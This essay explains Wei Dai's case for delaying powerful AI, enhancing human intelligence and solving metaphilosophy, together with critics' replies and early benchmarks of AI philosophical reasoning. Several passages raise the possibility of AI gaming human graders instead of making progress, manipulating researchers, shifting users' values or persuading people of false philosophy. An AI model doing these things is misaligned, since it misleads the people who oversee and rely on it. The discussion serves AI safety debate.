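# Wei Dai's Proposal to Slow AI and Enhance Human Intelligence to Solve Metaphilosophy

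## What Wei Dai proposes and how he came to it

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk since at least 2011, thinks humanity should hold back more powerful AI for decades, let people become more intelligent, and only then decide what to build. He put this most compactly in a June 2024 comment on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. Dai saw two main ways the arrival of advanced AI could end well. Either humanity gets lucky and the safety problems turn out to be pretty easy, or AI development pauses, people get smarter through things like embryo selection (choosing which IVF embryo to implant by a genetic score that predicts a trait), and the smarter people solve the problems. He wrote that he mainly pushes for the pause, but he worried that he could prevent the lucky outcome by persuading people that the problems are hopeless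 when a little more effort would have solved them.

Dai gave more detail when readers questioned him. In the best scenario he could think of, luck aside, governments subsidise embryo selection, everyone who takes part has more intelligent children, and this continues for a few generations. Then humanity builds general AI or debates what else to do. One reader had asked whether a class of very clever people would subjugate everyone else, perhaps more easily than an AI could, since they would already understand human nature well. Dai answered that if intelligence rose across the population, social dynamics shouldn't be too different from today's. That holds only if most people take part, and he didn't argue that they would.

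Much of what these smarter people would have to solve is philosophy and the metaphilosophy behind it. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how philosophical reasoning works and what counts as progress in it. Dai uses "solving" metaphilosophy to mean understanding philosophical reasoning as well as we understand mathematical reasoning. Mathematicians can say what a proof is and have a computer check one line by line, but nobody can do the same for an argument about consciousness. Dai uses "philosophical competence" to mean the ability of a person or an AI to reach good answers to questions that, like those about consciousness, have no agreed method.

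Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a 2026 podcast interview, introduces Dai as known for cryptography and cryptocurrency systems, and for work on AI safety, decision theory and metaphilosophy. Apart from the cryptography, he describes this work as one line of inquiry. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) he recalled that at about 20 he thought Bayesian probability, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, had more or less solved the philosophy of science. Then he ran into puzzles about what someone should believe if they might have been copied or might have forgotten something. He and others made some progress but got stuck, so he asked where probability theory comes from. That led him at about 25 to decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, which turned out to be hard too. Decision theory seemed to come from philosophers doing philosophy,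 and by 35 he was asking what philosophy is.

He estimates that at each step, 90 to 99 percent of the people who had come that far went no further. By 45 he wasn't making much progress alone and could find almost nobody else working on the question. Four people he knew in AI safety each had a different reason for not working on it. One expected the first aligned AI to make human uploading possible quickly, after which the uploads could do the philosophy. Another had an idea for making AI philosophically competent but was too busy to write it up. The third kept the subject at the back of their mind, and the fourth thought it was important but was better at something else.

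A commenter under the same post doubted that there is a correct way to do philosophy, any more than there are "right preferences", and thought the concept of metaphilosophy so broad that anyone who thinks hard enough about anything arrives at it. The commenter also thought that good philosophy needs constant contact with reality, and that running a company might teach more of it than sitting and thinking. Dai asked which philosophical questions running a company would clear up. He accepted that there may be no right way to do philosophy, and wished more people would study that possibility. Another reader concluded that if there are no right answers, people have even more reason to settle which approaches they endorse before they hand the thinking to an AI, which supports Dai's case.

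### The argument in five steps

Dai has never published the case as a list of premises. Put together from his posts and comments, it goes roughly like this.

1. A good long-term future depends on getting hard philosophical questions right. It would count against this if the big irreversible decisions came out the same under most answers, or if sound institutions and ordinary decency were enough. The commenter who doubted metaphilosophy holds something close to that: people who aim for "good enough" instead of maximising some theory of the good would avoid most of the worst futures.

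2. People today answer these questions badly, and mostly don't notice. As examples Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, gave FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and the early Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that hoped to build safe AI itself. Both, he thinks, tried to maximise their impact while taking their own philosophical and strategic competence for granted. (Strategic competence is the ability to choose well among large, long-range courses of action, as distinct from carrying out a given task.) One reader objected that FTX looks like fraud plus bad incentives, which seems fair. The long record of disagreement among philosophers is probably better evidence.

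3. AI cannot yet be trusted to answer them for us. Dai's reason is that humans would have to mark the work. We have no test of philosophical progress apart from human judgment, and an AI may find it easier to game that judgment than to make progress. The evidence to watch is whether the philosophical ability of AI systems keeps up with their coding and mathematics, and whether anyone finds a way of telling that doesn't come down to how persuasive the output is.

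4. More time and more intelligence would improve the odds. Genetics bears on how much intelligence people could gain. It is harder to find out whether cleverer people do better philosophy, or only defend their opinions more ably. Dai has noticed the difficulty himself: in 2024 he remarked that many people seem plenty smart and are still stuck on primitive ideas about AI risk.

5. So humanity should delay AI and enhance people. This needs more than the claims above it. Governments would have to keep a pause going for at least the time a generation takes to grow up, and nothing worse could happen during the wait. The evidence here is political and historical, and philosophy won't supply it.

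The proposal depends most on Dai's distrust of AI. If AI could do philosophy reliably, the poor state of human philosophy would be a reason to build it sooner. The claim about intelligence matters almost as much, because a pause in which people got no better at philosophy would only delay the problem.

### From 2011 to 2026

Dai proposed enhancing human intelligence before he found the fuller philosophical case for it. In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011), he asked in what direction people should nudge the future to get a good Singularity, the point at which intelligence greater than ours takes over the course of events. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series of posts on AI strategy, later opened with the same question and credited him with it. Dai assumed that humanity will sooner or later want at least one Friendly superintelligence, which is an AI or improved human mind that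 far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks and reliably acts for human good. He thought that without one, either an unfriendly superintelligence would eventually arise or civilisation would collapse. He suspected that unenhanced humans could build an unfriendly superintelligence but not a Friendly one. His alternative was to invest in cloning or embryo selection, try to delay all significant AI work, and wait for the resulting geniuses to grow up and do the research. LessWrong readers knew this as "IA first", for intelligence amplification.

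In 2012 he sketched a plan for cloning people of exceptional ability and raising them to work together towards a set goal. Philosophy became central in *The argument from philosophical difficulty*, where Dai (2019) argued that steering humanity's future means solving many philosophical problems beyond AI safety. He reviewed the ways of solving them and found none easy. In 2022 he quoted his 2011 strategy again and asked why no organisation was putting serious money into it. The 2024 comment combined the AI pause and human enhancement in a single sentence, and in 2025 he turned to what he thought had misled the field. In July 2026 he proposed the "Long Self-Correction", a long process of repairing human flaws before anyone builds superintelligence. He offered the name as an alternative to both "AI pause" and the Long Reflection, an older proposal for a long, safe period in which humanity works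 out its values before taking irreversible steps.

Dai has consistently proposed improving people before building powerful AI, but his reasons have changed considerably. In 2011, he wanted enhanced people to be the researchers who would get Friendly AI right. By 2026, his concern was with humans in general. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that they are too flawed to build powerful AI safely, to oversee it, or even to be what it is aligned to. The flaws Dai lists include being bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, having no workable moral framework, and being easy to manipulate. He chose these partly because they seem hard to fix even with intelligence enhancement.

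That last remark seems hard to reconcile with the 2024 comment, in which getting smarter comes first and the solutions follow. But Dai doesn't seem to have dropped enhancement. When someone on the Effective Altruism Forum described his plan A as a pause plus human intelligence enhancement and asked for a plan B, he answered without disputing the description. He added that he had recently come to think humans are terrible at strategy as well as philosophy, so good strategic advice from AI would help a lot if a pause proved impossible. Enhancement was nearly his whole plan in 2011 and now looks like one part of it.

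### The plan he was arguing against

In 2011 the best-known plan on LessWrong was to build a Friendly AI before anyone else built an unfriendly one. It came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder and a co-founder of MIRI. Dai copied the core of Yudkowsky's reasoning into the discussion under *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*. Yudkowsky argued that if AI is far harder than enhancement, enhanced people will arrive first anyway, and work on Friendly AI will have done no harm. But waiting for them could be fatal if AI is easier, so delaying work on Friendly AI helps only in a small range of cases. Yudkowsky didn't claim to be very confident in this, and said he might switch jobs if a safer and easier way of augmenting people turned up.

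One reply there disputed the words "no harm". It argued that if unfriendly AI is about as hard as enhancement, and Friendly AI much harder, then work on Friendly AI draws resources away from enhancement and makes unfriendly AI more likely to come first. Another reply described how that might happen. A Friendly AI project would spur rivals, its ideas and code would leak, its builders might produce an unfriendly AI by accident, and they could hardly campaign against AI while building it. The point about rivals has proved correct if the critic under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* is right that people from LessWrong and the effective altruism movement largely started or supported the labs now racing each other.

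Dai's 2025 comment was about the habits of mind this plan left behind, including the race itself and the belief that metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true, was a solved problem. On that view, values could wait, and decision theory became the most important open question in philosophy for AI safety. Dai admitted that he had benefited from this because it made his existing interest look central, and he thought that might be why he hadn't argued hard enough. His own contribution to the field was "updateless decision theory", which combined a guess at Yudkowsky's idea with his own and other people's. Yudkowsky had held back his decision theory as a test and dropped hints about it, and by Dai's account nobody at the institute got very close until Dai posted his.

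Dai's remaining complaint was that alignment researchers, who try to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, were too confident about philosophy. They thought that academic philosophers are bad at their jobs but that the problems aren't very hard, so the researchers could settle them along the way. Dai agrees that academic philosophy has its troubles, but he thinks the problems are hard and that a shortage of competent philosophers is one more sign that civilisation isn't ready for advanced AI. He compared AI companies to a firm building a fusion reactor with engineers and no physicists, and knew of only one professional philosopher, Amanda Askell, on any of their staffs. The comparison is a little generous to philosophy, which lacks physics' record of settled results, and that lack is what worries Dai in the first place.

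Yudkowsky has reversed his position on racing. The companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Nate Soares, responds to the question *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* by arguing that it makes no difference who wins, because nobody knows how to control what they would be building. Dai acknowledges the change and wants the field to correct the other two beliefs as well.

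Vanessa Kosoy, who leads research at CORAL, a group that works on the mathematics of AI alignment, disagreed that racing was a mistake. She replied to Dai that humanity absolutely does need to race to build a Friendly AI, and should also try to ban unfriendly AI. She saw no contradiction, since a plan can have several parallel parts. In her view, philosophers had failed because they lacked the right tools, which theoretical computer science now supplies. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that restating an ethical problem in a formalism may remove everything that made people care about it.

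On the parallel efforts, someone answered that calling the race "plan A" means giving it more resources than any other path. She replied that by racing she meant going as fast as possible, not beating other people. She added that even governance that went about as well as possible would only gain time, so the final solution must come from technical research. Dai's plan also treats a pause as a way to gain time. The practical disagreement is over whether today's researchers should try to build a Friendly AI during the pause, which depends on how much their work would help people building AI that isn't Friendly.

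## Why philosophy would have to be understood before AI takes decisions

Dai wants the extra time mostly for philosophy. He gave his reasons in a 2019 post, *The argument from philosophical difficulty*. He asked how a world with powerful AI could get the right answers to hard philosophical questions, assuming everything else about the AI went well. At first he could think of three ways. People could solve the important problems beforehand and program in the answers. They could solve metaphilosophy and program that in, leaving the AI to find the answers. Or they could have the AI either learn philosophical reasoning from people or simulate people who do the philosophy for it.

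Solving every philosophical problem before AI takes decisions would probably take too long. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai wrote that someone working alone has little chance of reaching justified confidence on many philosophical problems, even in a lifetime, and that humanity has worked on some of them for thousands of years without a final answer. Solving metaphilosophy would avoid this difficulty, but he didn't expect anyone to manage it before general AI arrives. He called it a small chance of a high return. He also thought someone had to try, if only to produce evidence that the problem is hard, because otherwise he didn't know how to persuade people to accept a sacrifice as great as stopping technological progress. He was also dissatisfied with the idea of having AI learn philosophy from people, since much of philosophers' thinking is never written down.

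Other people later suggested two more routes, which made Dai slightly more optimistic. In the first, called the Long Reflection, everyone would agree to stop developing technology some time after AI but before space colonisation, and humans would spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with help from AI. This would take worldwide coordination, which Dai thinks is hard to get. The second relies on corrigible AI, which accepts correction and does what its users want. Some users would care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs would keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until they had the answers.

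Dai objects to the corrigible route because AI could change what its users value, on purpose or by accident. In a fast-moving world, an AI would have to ask its user about many things, and the questions themselves could change the user's values. Competition would also push AI providers to give users what they ask for, including risky things. If the AI answered to its makers instead, they would hold tremendous power, which also corrupts.

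One reader called all this an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that he had only listed the ways he and others could think of, and that when people work on a problem for some time and find every plausible approach difficult, this is useful evidence that the problem is hard. It is some evidence, but not much when so few people have tried. Another reader asked how much philosophy a "pretty good" future needs, rather than the best possible one. Dai granted a significant chance that we get lucky and the answer is "not that much", but he didn't want to rely on it.

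### How a wrong answer could become permanent

Suppose a company has to decide what its AI tells people who ask whether AI systems can suffer. Nobody knows the answer, so the company picks the one its staff find sensible, "no", and rewards the AI for giving it. Lawmakers consult the AI and pass laws that assume AI systems can't suffer. Businesses come to depend on running billions of copies that nobody has to treat well, and the next generation of AI learns from text the last one wrote. Anyone who has doubts will probably discuss them with an AI trained to say "no". If that answer is wrong, there is suffering on an enormous scale and no obvious way to find out, because an AI trained to deny that it suffers will deny it whether or not it does.

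A mistaken decision to give digital minds political rights could last just as long. In an interview with Forethought, the ethics blogger Matthew Adelstein discussed a future in which digital minds vastly outnumber humans. If those minds deserve political rights, ordinary democratic principles may imply that they should make most decisions. But if they feel nothing, humans would have given up control to protect beings that have no welfare, and might not have the votes to take it back.

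It isn't clear that people could escape the problem by building a smarter AI and asking it. A commenter under *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* compared this to passing a hot potato from one hand to the other. For example, before people could have an AI solve the problem of qualia, which are what experiences feel like from the inside, they would have to control the AI. That requires specifying human values, which in turn requires saying something about qualia. Whatever they assume about qualia will probably affect the AI's answer.

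### Checking a proof and checking an argument

Dai describes philosophy in several overlapping ways. It is what people do with confusing questions that they have no established method for answering. It is also how they cope with unfamiliar situations, such as having to decide whether insects or learning algorithms deserve moral concern. People can sometimes notice that a case is unlike any they have met and feel confused, whereas the machine-learning systems of 2019 would extrapolate more or less at random. Philosophy may even work on any problem, but it is very slow, so people have benefited most from using it to find faster methods, as they did with logic and the philosophy of science. Metaphilosophy would likewise use philosophy to find faster ways of doing philosophy.

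In mathematics, unlike philosophy, a proof ends the argument once it has been checked. Dai compared mathematics to NP, the class of computing problems whose solutions are quick to check even if they are slow to find. In philosophy, people can answer an argument with a counterargument, then answer that with another, and possibly no fixed number of rounds settles the matter. One commenter explained that philosophers have no agreed set of basic steps, so somebody can always think of a new reason to reject a step everyone had accepted.

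Dai also compared philosophy to a theoretical computer, described by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can edit what it has already printed. It solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and the final output is right, but someone watching never knows whether it has finished. Another commenter's remark about the definition of knowledge illustrates this. By that commenter's count, philosophers had accepted for some 2,300 years that knowledge is justified true belief when Edmund Gettier thought of counterexamples.

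Suppose someone trains an AI to imitate that computer from its visible output. The computer may have internal state that nobody can observe, and without knowing how it works, nobody can tell whether the imitation will reach the same answers. Dai applied this to people by splitting philosophical reasoning into three parts. People propose ideas and arguments, evaluate them, and change in some hidden way that affects what they propose and find convincing next. There is little data on how people come up with ideas and none on the hidden changes. Dai thought it was tempting to have AI learn only the evaluating and then search for the arguments that score best, but he didn't see how anyone could be confident that leaving out the other two parts is safe.

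A reader proposed building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and trusting them once they agree with each other and with careful people. Dai answered that the models might all fail on classes of problems that nobody has thought of yet and so nobody would know to test. Someone else doubted that metaphilosophy would be easier to solve than philosophy, since we wouldn't expect much from a person who can't do mathematics and works on metamathematics instead. Dai thought a general solution can be easier than a particular one. For example, a program with a good decision theory could solve a complicated decision that its programmer doesn't understand. That's true once you have the decision theory, but Dai's own years of work on it suggest that the general problem can be pretty hard too.

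In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai gave a cruder reason for pessimism. Image generators at the time produced beautiful landscapes but drew hands with six fingers. Common explanations included that good pictures of hands made up little of the training data and that many of the others were too poor to learn from. He thought the same was true of philosophy. But philosophy lacks three advantages that hands have: anyone can spot a bad hand at a glance, people understand anatomy, and developers can always take more photographs. Dai later reported that AI had become much better at drawing hands, though leading models still couldn't count the fingers in a picture. Shown eight, three models answered ten and one answered twelve. The improvement in drawing doesn't count against his argument, because he expected feedback to work for hands.

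Philosophers don't agree on what good philosophy looks like. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* wrote that rival traditions mostly ignore each other. The commenter thought ChatGPT seemed to belong to the analytic tradition, which is dominant in English-speaking universities, and said their "continental" friends disliked this. A company that hires philosophers to grade its AI has to choose between these traditions, whether or not it notices.

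Philosophers also judge arguments partly by who made them. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, thinks journals should reject AI-written papers. His reason, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), is that a human expert's authorship is itself evidence that a view is worth thinking about. Nobody needs that kind of evidence for a proof that a computer has checked.

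### What the measurements show so far

Dai was still thinking about this gap in June 2026, when he discussed on Forethought's podcast whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence must fall dangerously behind its abilities in coding, mathematics and science. AI has done very well in mathematics. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study questions that have no accessible right answer and no accepted method, which they contrast with the Riemann hypothesis. A proof settles a mathematical question like that, whoever or whatever wrote it. But if an AI came up with the right answer about free will, it isn't clear how anyone would know.

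Cooper and colleagues' dataset comes closest to measuring the philosophical side. It contains short arguments on subjects including ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind, and 951 critiques of them, about half written by AI. Six people rated the critiques on qualities such as how central the attacked point is and how well the attack succeeds. AI models then rated the critiques too, and the researchers checked whether each model ordered pairs of critiques as Cooper had, with larger penalties where she saw a larger difference. Random ratings gave an error of 0.173. GPT-3.5 did only slightly better, at 0.158, while GPT-5 reached 0.080.

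One item shows what the models can get wrong. It includes an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken because that premise only describes what she believes, and the moral claim comes in with the premise that all her beliefs are true. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

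The results give some support to both sides. Newer and larger models generally did better, as you'd expect if philosophical competence comes with general ability. But "thinking", where a model reasons at length before it answers, made little difference. It improved Claude Opus 4.1's score from 0.090 to 0.086 and worsened Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this kind of thinking mainly on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy, which is roughly the gap Dai predicted.

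The test covers only models from 2025 and earlier, and mostly compares them with one person's judgment. AI-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, and the researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong, so a model could do well by recognising the style alone. The test also measures only the evaluation of arguments, the part of philosophy that Dai thought AI might learn most easily, and not the ability to come up with original ideas.

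Other evidence is thinner. Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, followed 16 philosophy scholars and students for three years and had them rate answers without telling them which came from an AI. In yearly interviews, the participants went from resisting AI to accepting it as a tool, and then to doubting that it was capable of genuine philosophical thought. They found it good at formal logic and reproducing knowledge but weak on originality. The study is too small to settle much, but it suggests that people can find AI useful for philosophy without believing that it philosophises. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, built a benchmark to test whether models understand legal philosophy and can apply it to legal reasoning, a much narrower skill than working out which philosophy is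 right.

The *AI Philosophy Competition* will test whether AI can produce philosophy. Entrants had until 31 October 2026 to submit essays written mainly by AI. The judges include the philosophers David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and they will announce results at the end of January. There is still no adequate measure of whether AI can do good new philosophy, and even a clear winner would only show that an essay impressed good judges.

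Some parts of philosophy may fall on the mathematical side of the gap. *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?* argues that AI help looks most promising with proofs, and warns that training AI on the rest of moral philosophy could make it better at persuading people of false positions. Dai complained in 2024 that more people were visibly working on improving AI's hands than its philosophy. Steinbauer (2026), in the *News* column of the magazine *Philosophy Now*, reports that AI companies are now recruiting philosophers for their expertise in ethics, reasoning and AI safety.

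### The case for letting AI do the philosophy

A commenter under *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* asked why AI wouldn't learn philosophy from the existing literature and human feedback, as it learns other things. The commenter argued that if it failed, people would notice and wouldn't give it power, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. The commenter also thought that AI giving answers that only look good is a general problem, and saw no reason to single out philosophy. Dai replied that people can probably recover from a bad economic policy, but may not recover if large groups use new technology to lock in their present values as a show of loyalty to a religion or ideology, or if AI gets very good at persuading people of bad philosophy. The comparison with mathematicians seems weak to me because mistakes in mathematics are much easier to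 notice than mistakes in philosophy.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had made a more careful case in 2019, in the thread under *The argument from philosophical difficulty*. He was most optimistic about corrigible AI overseen by people who care about philosophy. Many of the problems Dai raised, he argued, don't come from AI. If a question can corrupt someone's values, it could do so when they think of it themselves, and an AI could help them develop a theory of value corruption before it asks anything dangerous. If metaphilosophy can be solved, it should be easier to solve with a corrigible AI than without one. Dai replied that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI that is bad at philosophy won't help much with it, while it greatly speeds up technology.

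Shah wasn't convinced that the gap would grow. He reasoned that animals have a little technology but no philosophy, so humans may be only just capable of philosophy, and AI could have more room to improve on them there. He called these intuitions extremely fragile. Dai pointed out that science has experiments to correct its mistakes, and that companies will invest more in technical ability because customers want it. Shah accepted the point about experiments, at least where developers train AI directly on the work. He stayed optimistic, but he removed his optimism from his newsletter summary because he had no good arguments for it. Dai accepted that AI might become good at philosophy for the same unknown reason that humans did, but he asked what we would do if human-level AI arrived and was not good at philosophy.

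The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks philosophy is a science whose methods differ from those of other sciences no more than those sciences' methods differ from each other. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) argues that, on this view, an AI able to automate the sciences could automate philosophy too, which would make Dai's worry look misplaced, though the post sides with Dai overall. Someone replying to the post asked why, if Williamson is right, logic gives a formal account of mathematics and Solomonoff induction (a mathematical rule for predicting data that favours simpler explanations) gives one of science, but nothing remotely similar exists for philosophy. This difference would need explaining even if Williamson is right about how philosophers work.

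Adelstein's fullest defence of AI philosophy is *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest essay for Forethought under his pen name, Bentham's Bulldog. He puts the odds at about 60% that the world could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. Even if it doesn't find them, he thinks it will probably get closer than humans. He argues that people came to know some philosophy even though evolution never selected them for it, so AI built to think clearly should do at least as well. For example, he claims to know the answer to Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which a coin toss decides whether someone wakes once or twice, with no memory of any earlier waking. He says that on waking she should give heads a probability of one third. A commenter on the Williamson post used people who stubbornly insist on one third as an example of how easily philosophers get stuck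 in wrong answers.

Adelstein also expects AI philosophy to move fast because it needs no experiments. Dai had long predicted the opposite, but he recently conceded a similar point, that AI might speed up philosophy and strategy more than science, which has to wait for results. But without experiments, there are also no experimental results to correct a mistaken argument.

One of the essay's two plans for dealing with this is an "escalating ladder", in which philosophers grade an AI until it is somewhat better than they are, then that AI grades the next one, and so on. This works if people and AIs can recognise philosophy better than their own, which Adelstein thinks they generally can. He admits that the ladder might lead to different endpoints, such as an ideal Kantian or an ideal utilitarian. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought, doubted that AIs grading AIs would work as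 well as it needs to.

The other plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is for developers to train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, see which does best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasting, and trust that one on philosophy. This plan is more promising because it tests the AI on something other than whether graders like its writing. But it assumes that good reasoning carries over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones. Adelstein concedes that it might not, especially in ethics, where the right answer may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Cooper and colleagues' findings about "thinking" are slight evidence against this assumption, though a superintelligence might be different.

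Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) that people can put most of this off. AI will have to apply human concepts to cases nobody has encountered, which takes philosophy, and he doubts there is always one correct way to do it. But he says humanity has never known its whole path in advance and only has to take the next few steps well. It can first build AI that follows instructions and doesn't go rogue, then use that AI to help with the harder philosophy. He expects advanced AI to be capable of human-like philosophy eventually, and worries more about whether it will be disposed to do it. His main exception is that any advanced AI helping with the research could manipulate the researchers, so it needs a good grasp of what counts as manipulation from the start. This exception would require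 much of what Dai asks for, because what counts as manipulation is the kind of question Dai says we don't know how to answer.

The hardest challenge for Dai compares AI with the people who would otherwise decide. Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum put it to the philosopher William MacAskill as one of three positions he might hold. On this view, if AI is at least as good as the best human philosophers on today's questions, there is no special reason to expect it to do worse than them on new ones. Humans are also much slower and more likely to make random mistakes. Besides, the best human philosophers won't be in charge, and today's Claude arguably has better philosophical reasoning and better values than the US president, Elon Musk or the general public.

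It's hard to deny that AI could beat that standard. But when mistakes are random, different people make different ones and can catch each other's, while copies of a single AI would tend to share theirs. Dai's reply raised the opposite problem, that AIs could give very different answers to different people. He asked whether anyone knows what Grok, the AI from Musk's company, tells Musk about philosophy. A leader who would reason better with Claude's help can still choose an AI that agrees with him.

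## How long AI would be held back, and until what is achieved

Dai asks for a pause of decades because he thinks that even if people never lost control of AI, it would raise some problems that take a very long time to solve. In 2025 MacAskill argued in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that effective altruists, who try to do the most good, should take on neglected problems such as the welfare of AI systems, AI persuasion and the concentration of power among a few people. Dai replied that without a pause of several decades, people probably can't solve all of these problems or even reduce them to an acceptable level. Protecting the welfare of AI systems may depend on understanding consciousness. Power may concentrate because of the way AI or an AI-based economy works, and there may be no good remedy. Defending people against very persuasive AI may require solving metaphilosophy, which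 he wrote may take at least multiple decades, judging by comparable fields such as metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics.

He also worried about starting a movement to solve these problems without saying early on that solving them might require a long pause. Such a movement would attract people whose income and standing came to depend on having good solutions, and those people would make it harder to agree on a pause later.

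The two fields Dai picked suggest a longer wait than he asks for. G. E. Moore started modern metaethics in 1903, and philosophers still disagree about whether there are moral facts. They have argued for much longer about whether numbers exist. So the comparison gives a minimum at best, and doesn't show whether metaphilosophy would take fifty years or five thousand.

But a field can produce useful results long before it answers its central question. Between 1879 and 1936, people working on the foundations of mathematics invented modern logic, proved that no consistent set of axioms captures all of arithmetic, and worked out what a computer can and can't calculate, all without agreeing on what numbers are. Similarly, it might be possible to find a dependable way of recognising manipulation without a full account of philosophical reasoning. One commenter made the general point that a field often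 needs only to make a particular sort of progress by a deadline, not to be finished. Some of the slowness may also just be due to neglect. Far fewer people have worked on metaphilosophy than on metaethics, and six years after Dai published a list of problems in AI alignment for philosophers, he knew of no concrete follow-up.

Dai has a better reason for expecting philosophy to be slow. He describes a tree of arguments, counterarguments and replies that grows exponentially, and nobody knows how much of it people have to explore to settle a question. If every argument drew three serious replies, the tenth round alone would contain 59,049 replies. People have to judge which branches to follow, and philosophers who have read the same literature still reach different conclusions. AI could extend the tree much faster, but it might follow the wrong branches or write more than anyone can read.

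Something like this happened under Dai's comment, where readers discussed one small part of AI welfare. One reader suggested defining an experience as bad overall if it includes a preference to be dead. Someone answered that evolution could have given us lives that are bad on balance and a desire to live anyway. Someone else asked why a passing bad experience should make anyone want to be dead. The reader then limited the definition to whole lives, and another commenter gave the example of a hero who has an awful life but stays alive to help others. The reader ended by trying another definition, based on whether someone would rather have an unfeeling duplicate take their place.

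### The Long Self-Correction

By July 2026 Dai was asking for time to correct human flaws as well as to solve problems. He complained in *The Long (Self-)Correction* that the term "AI pause" leaves out when the pause would end and what it is for. Presumably it is meant to make later AI safer, but he thinks the deeper problem is that humans aren't safe. "Long Reflection" suggests that people mainly lack time to think, and could also suggest that things will turn out fine if aligned AI helps us think or does the thinking for us. Dai wanted a somewhat negative name, so that people would remember how flawed they are at the start of the process and that it could fail.

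He lists eight flaws:

1. We have no workable moral framework. There are serious problems with consequentialism (judging acts by their results), deontology (judging them by duties) and virtue ethics (judging them by character).
2. We are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy.
3. We don't realise how bad we are at them, despite overwhelming evidence.
4. Morality in practice is a kind of status game, and in most places it works against careful strategy and philosophy.
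5. Much of our motivation is for things like power and rank, which some people can gain only if others lose. Almost nobody talks about this when discussing AI safety or the long-term future.
6. We are easy to manipulate, and we also go wrong by ourselves, through flattery, infatuation, hero worship, spirituality or plausible-sounding philosophy. Dai's examples of the philosophy are Ayn Rand's Objectivism and dialectical materialism, the official philosophy of Soviet communism.
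7. We don't understand the nature of philosophy, so we don't know even in principle how to fix many of these flaws.
8. We don't see how flawed we are, or how human and AI safety problems connect, so we put too much hope in partial solutions. People think, for example, that it would be enough to make AI obey humans or to have the right people win the AI race.

Dai left ignorance and our poor record at large-scale coordination off his list of flaws because he included only those that seem hardest to fix. One reader thought poor coordination was the most important flaw and gave climate change as an example. That's a strong objection, because governments would have to coordinate for decades before Dai's process could do much about the flaws he did list.

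The same reader doubted that every item on the list is a flaw. Societies may give philosophers low status because doing things is usually better than theorising about them, and without status as a reward many people might not do much. The reader also thought morality began as rules that helped tribes survive, so it's no surprise that neat theories fit it badly. On this view, Dai should say which specific questions people must answer before they do anything irreversible. That list would be shorter and easier to argue about, and it would give a pause a definite goal.

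Dai's main hope rests on the progress that humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made on these flaws over a very long time. If people preserve the environment in which this happened, and give nobody and nothing the power to derail it permanently, the progress may continue until they can justify reshaping the universe as they wish. Another reader saw nothing mysterious in this progress, arguing that machines made it easier for rich people to do without slaves and television made bad behavior riskier for public figures. This reader also thought our treatment of animals shows that most of the improvement is fake. It's hard to preserve the conditions for progress when nobody knows what they were, and if new technology was one of them, a long delay in technology could do some harm.

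Dai wants the process to come before superintelligence because he thinks humans are too flawed to try to build superintelligence. He gives no test for when the process is finished. A commenter asked how we would know when humans are safe, and someone suggested modelling the tension between technology and politics with equations and testing the model against history. In the next reply, a commenter said the answer had sounded like "never", which would make the idea unworkable.

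In other discussions Dai has mentioned nearer goals. He suggested ending a first pause only once people know how to build aligned AI that is competent at philosophy and strategy. He also thought that making collective deliberation work seems to require a convincing enough account of how to reason about values that everyone ends up agreeing with it. People might reach the first goal without becoming any less flawed, and they might never reach the second. How long Dai's pause would last depends heavily on which of these goals he means.

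### Toby Ord's reply

Toby Ord, the philosopher who set out the Long Reflection in *The Precipice* (2020), agreed with so much of *The Long (Self-)Correction* that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing. Dai lists the abilities people would have to improve during the reflection, and Ord would add scientific knowledge, such as what technology can achieve and what trade-offs the irreversible steps involve. Ord also draws hope from what he describes as thousands of years of messy improvement through philosophy, politics, religion and civil society. He would be cautious about giving the process a formal structure, because that could make it more likely to get stuck. He thinks the reflection would ideally last thousands of years, and has calculated an upper bound of millions, after which the delay would start to lose an appreciable part of the future.

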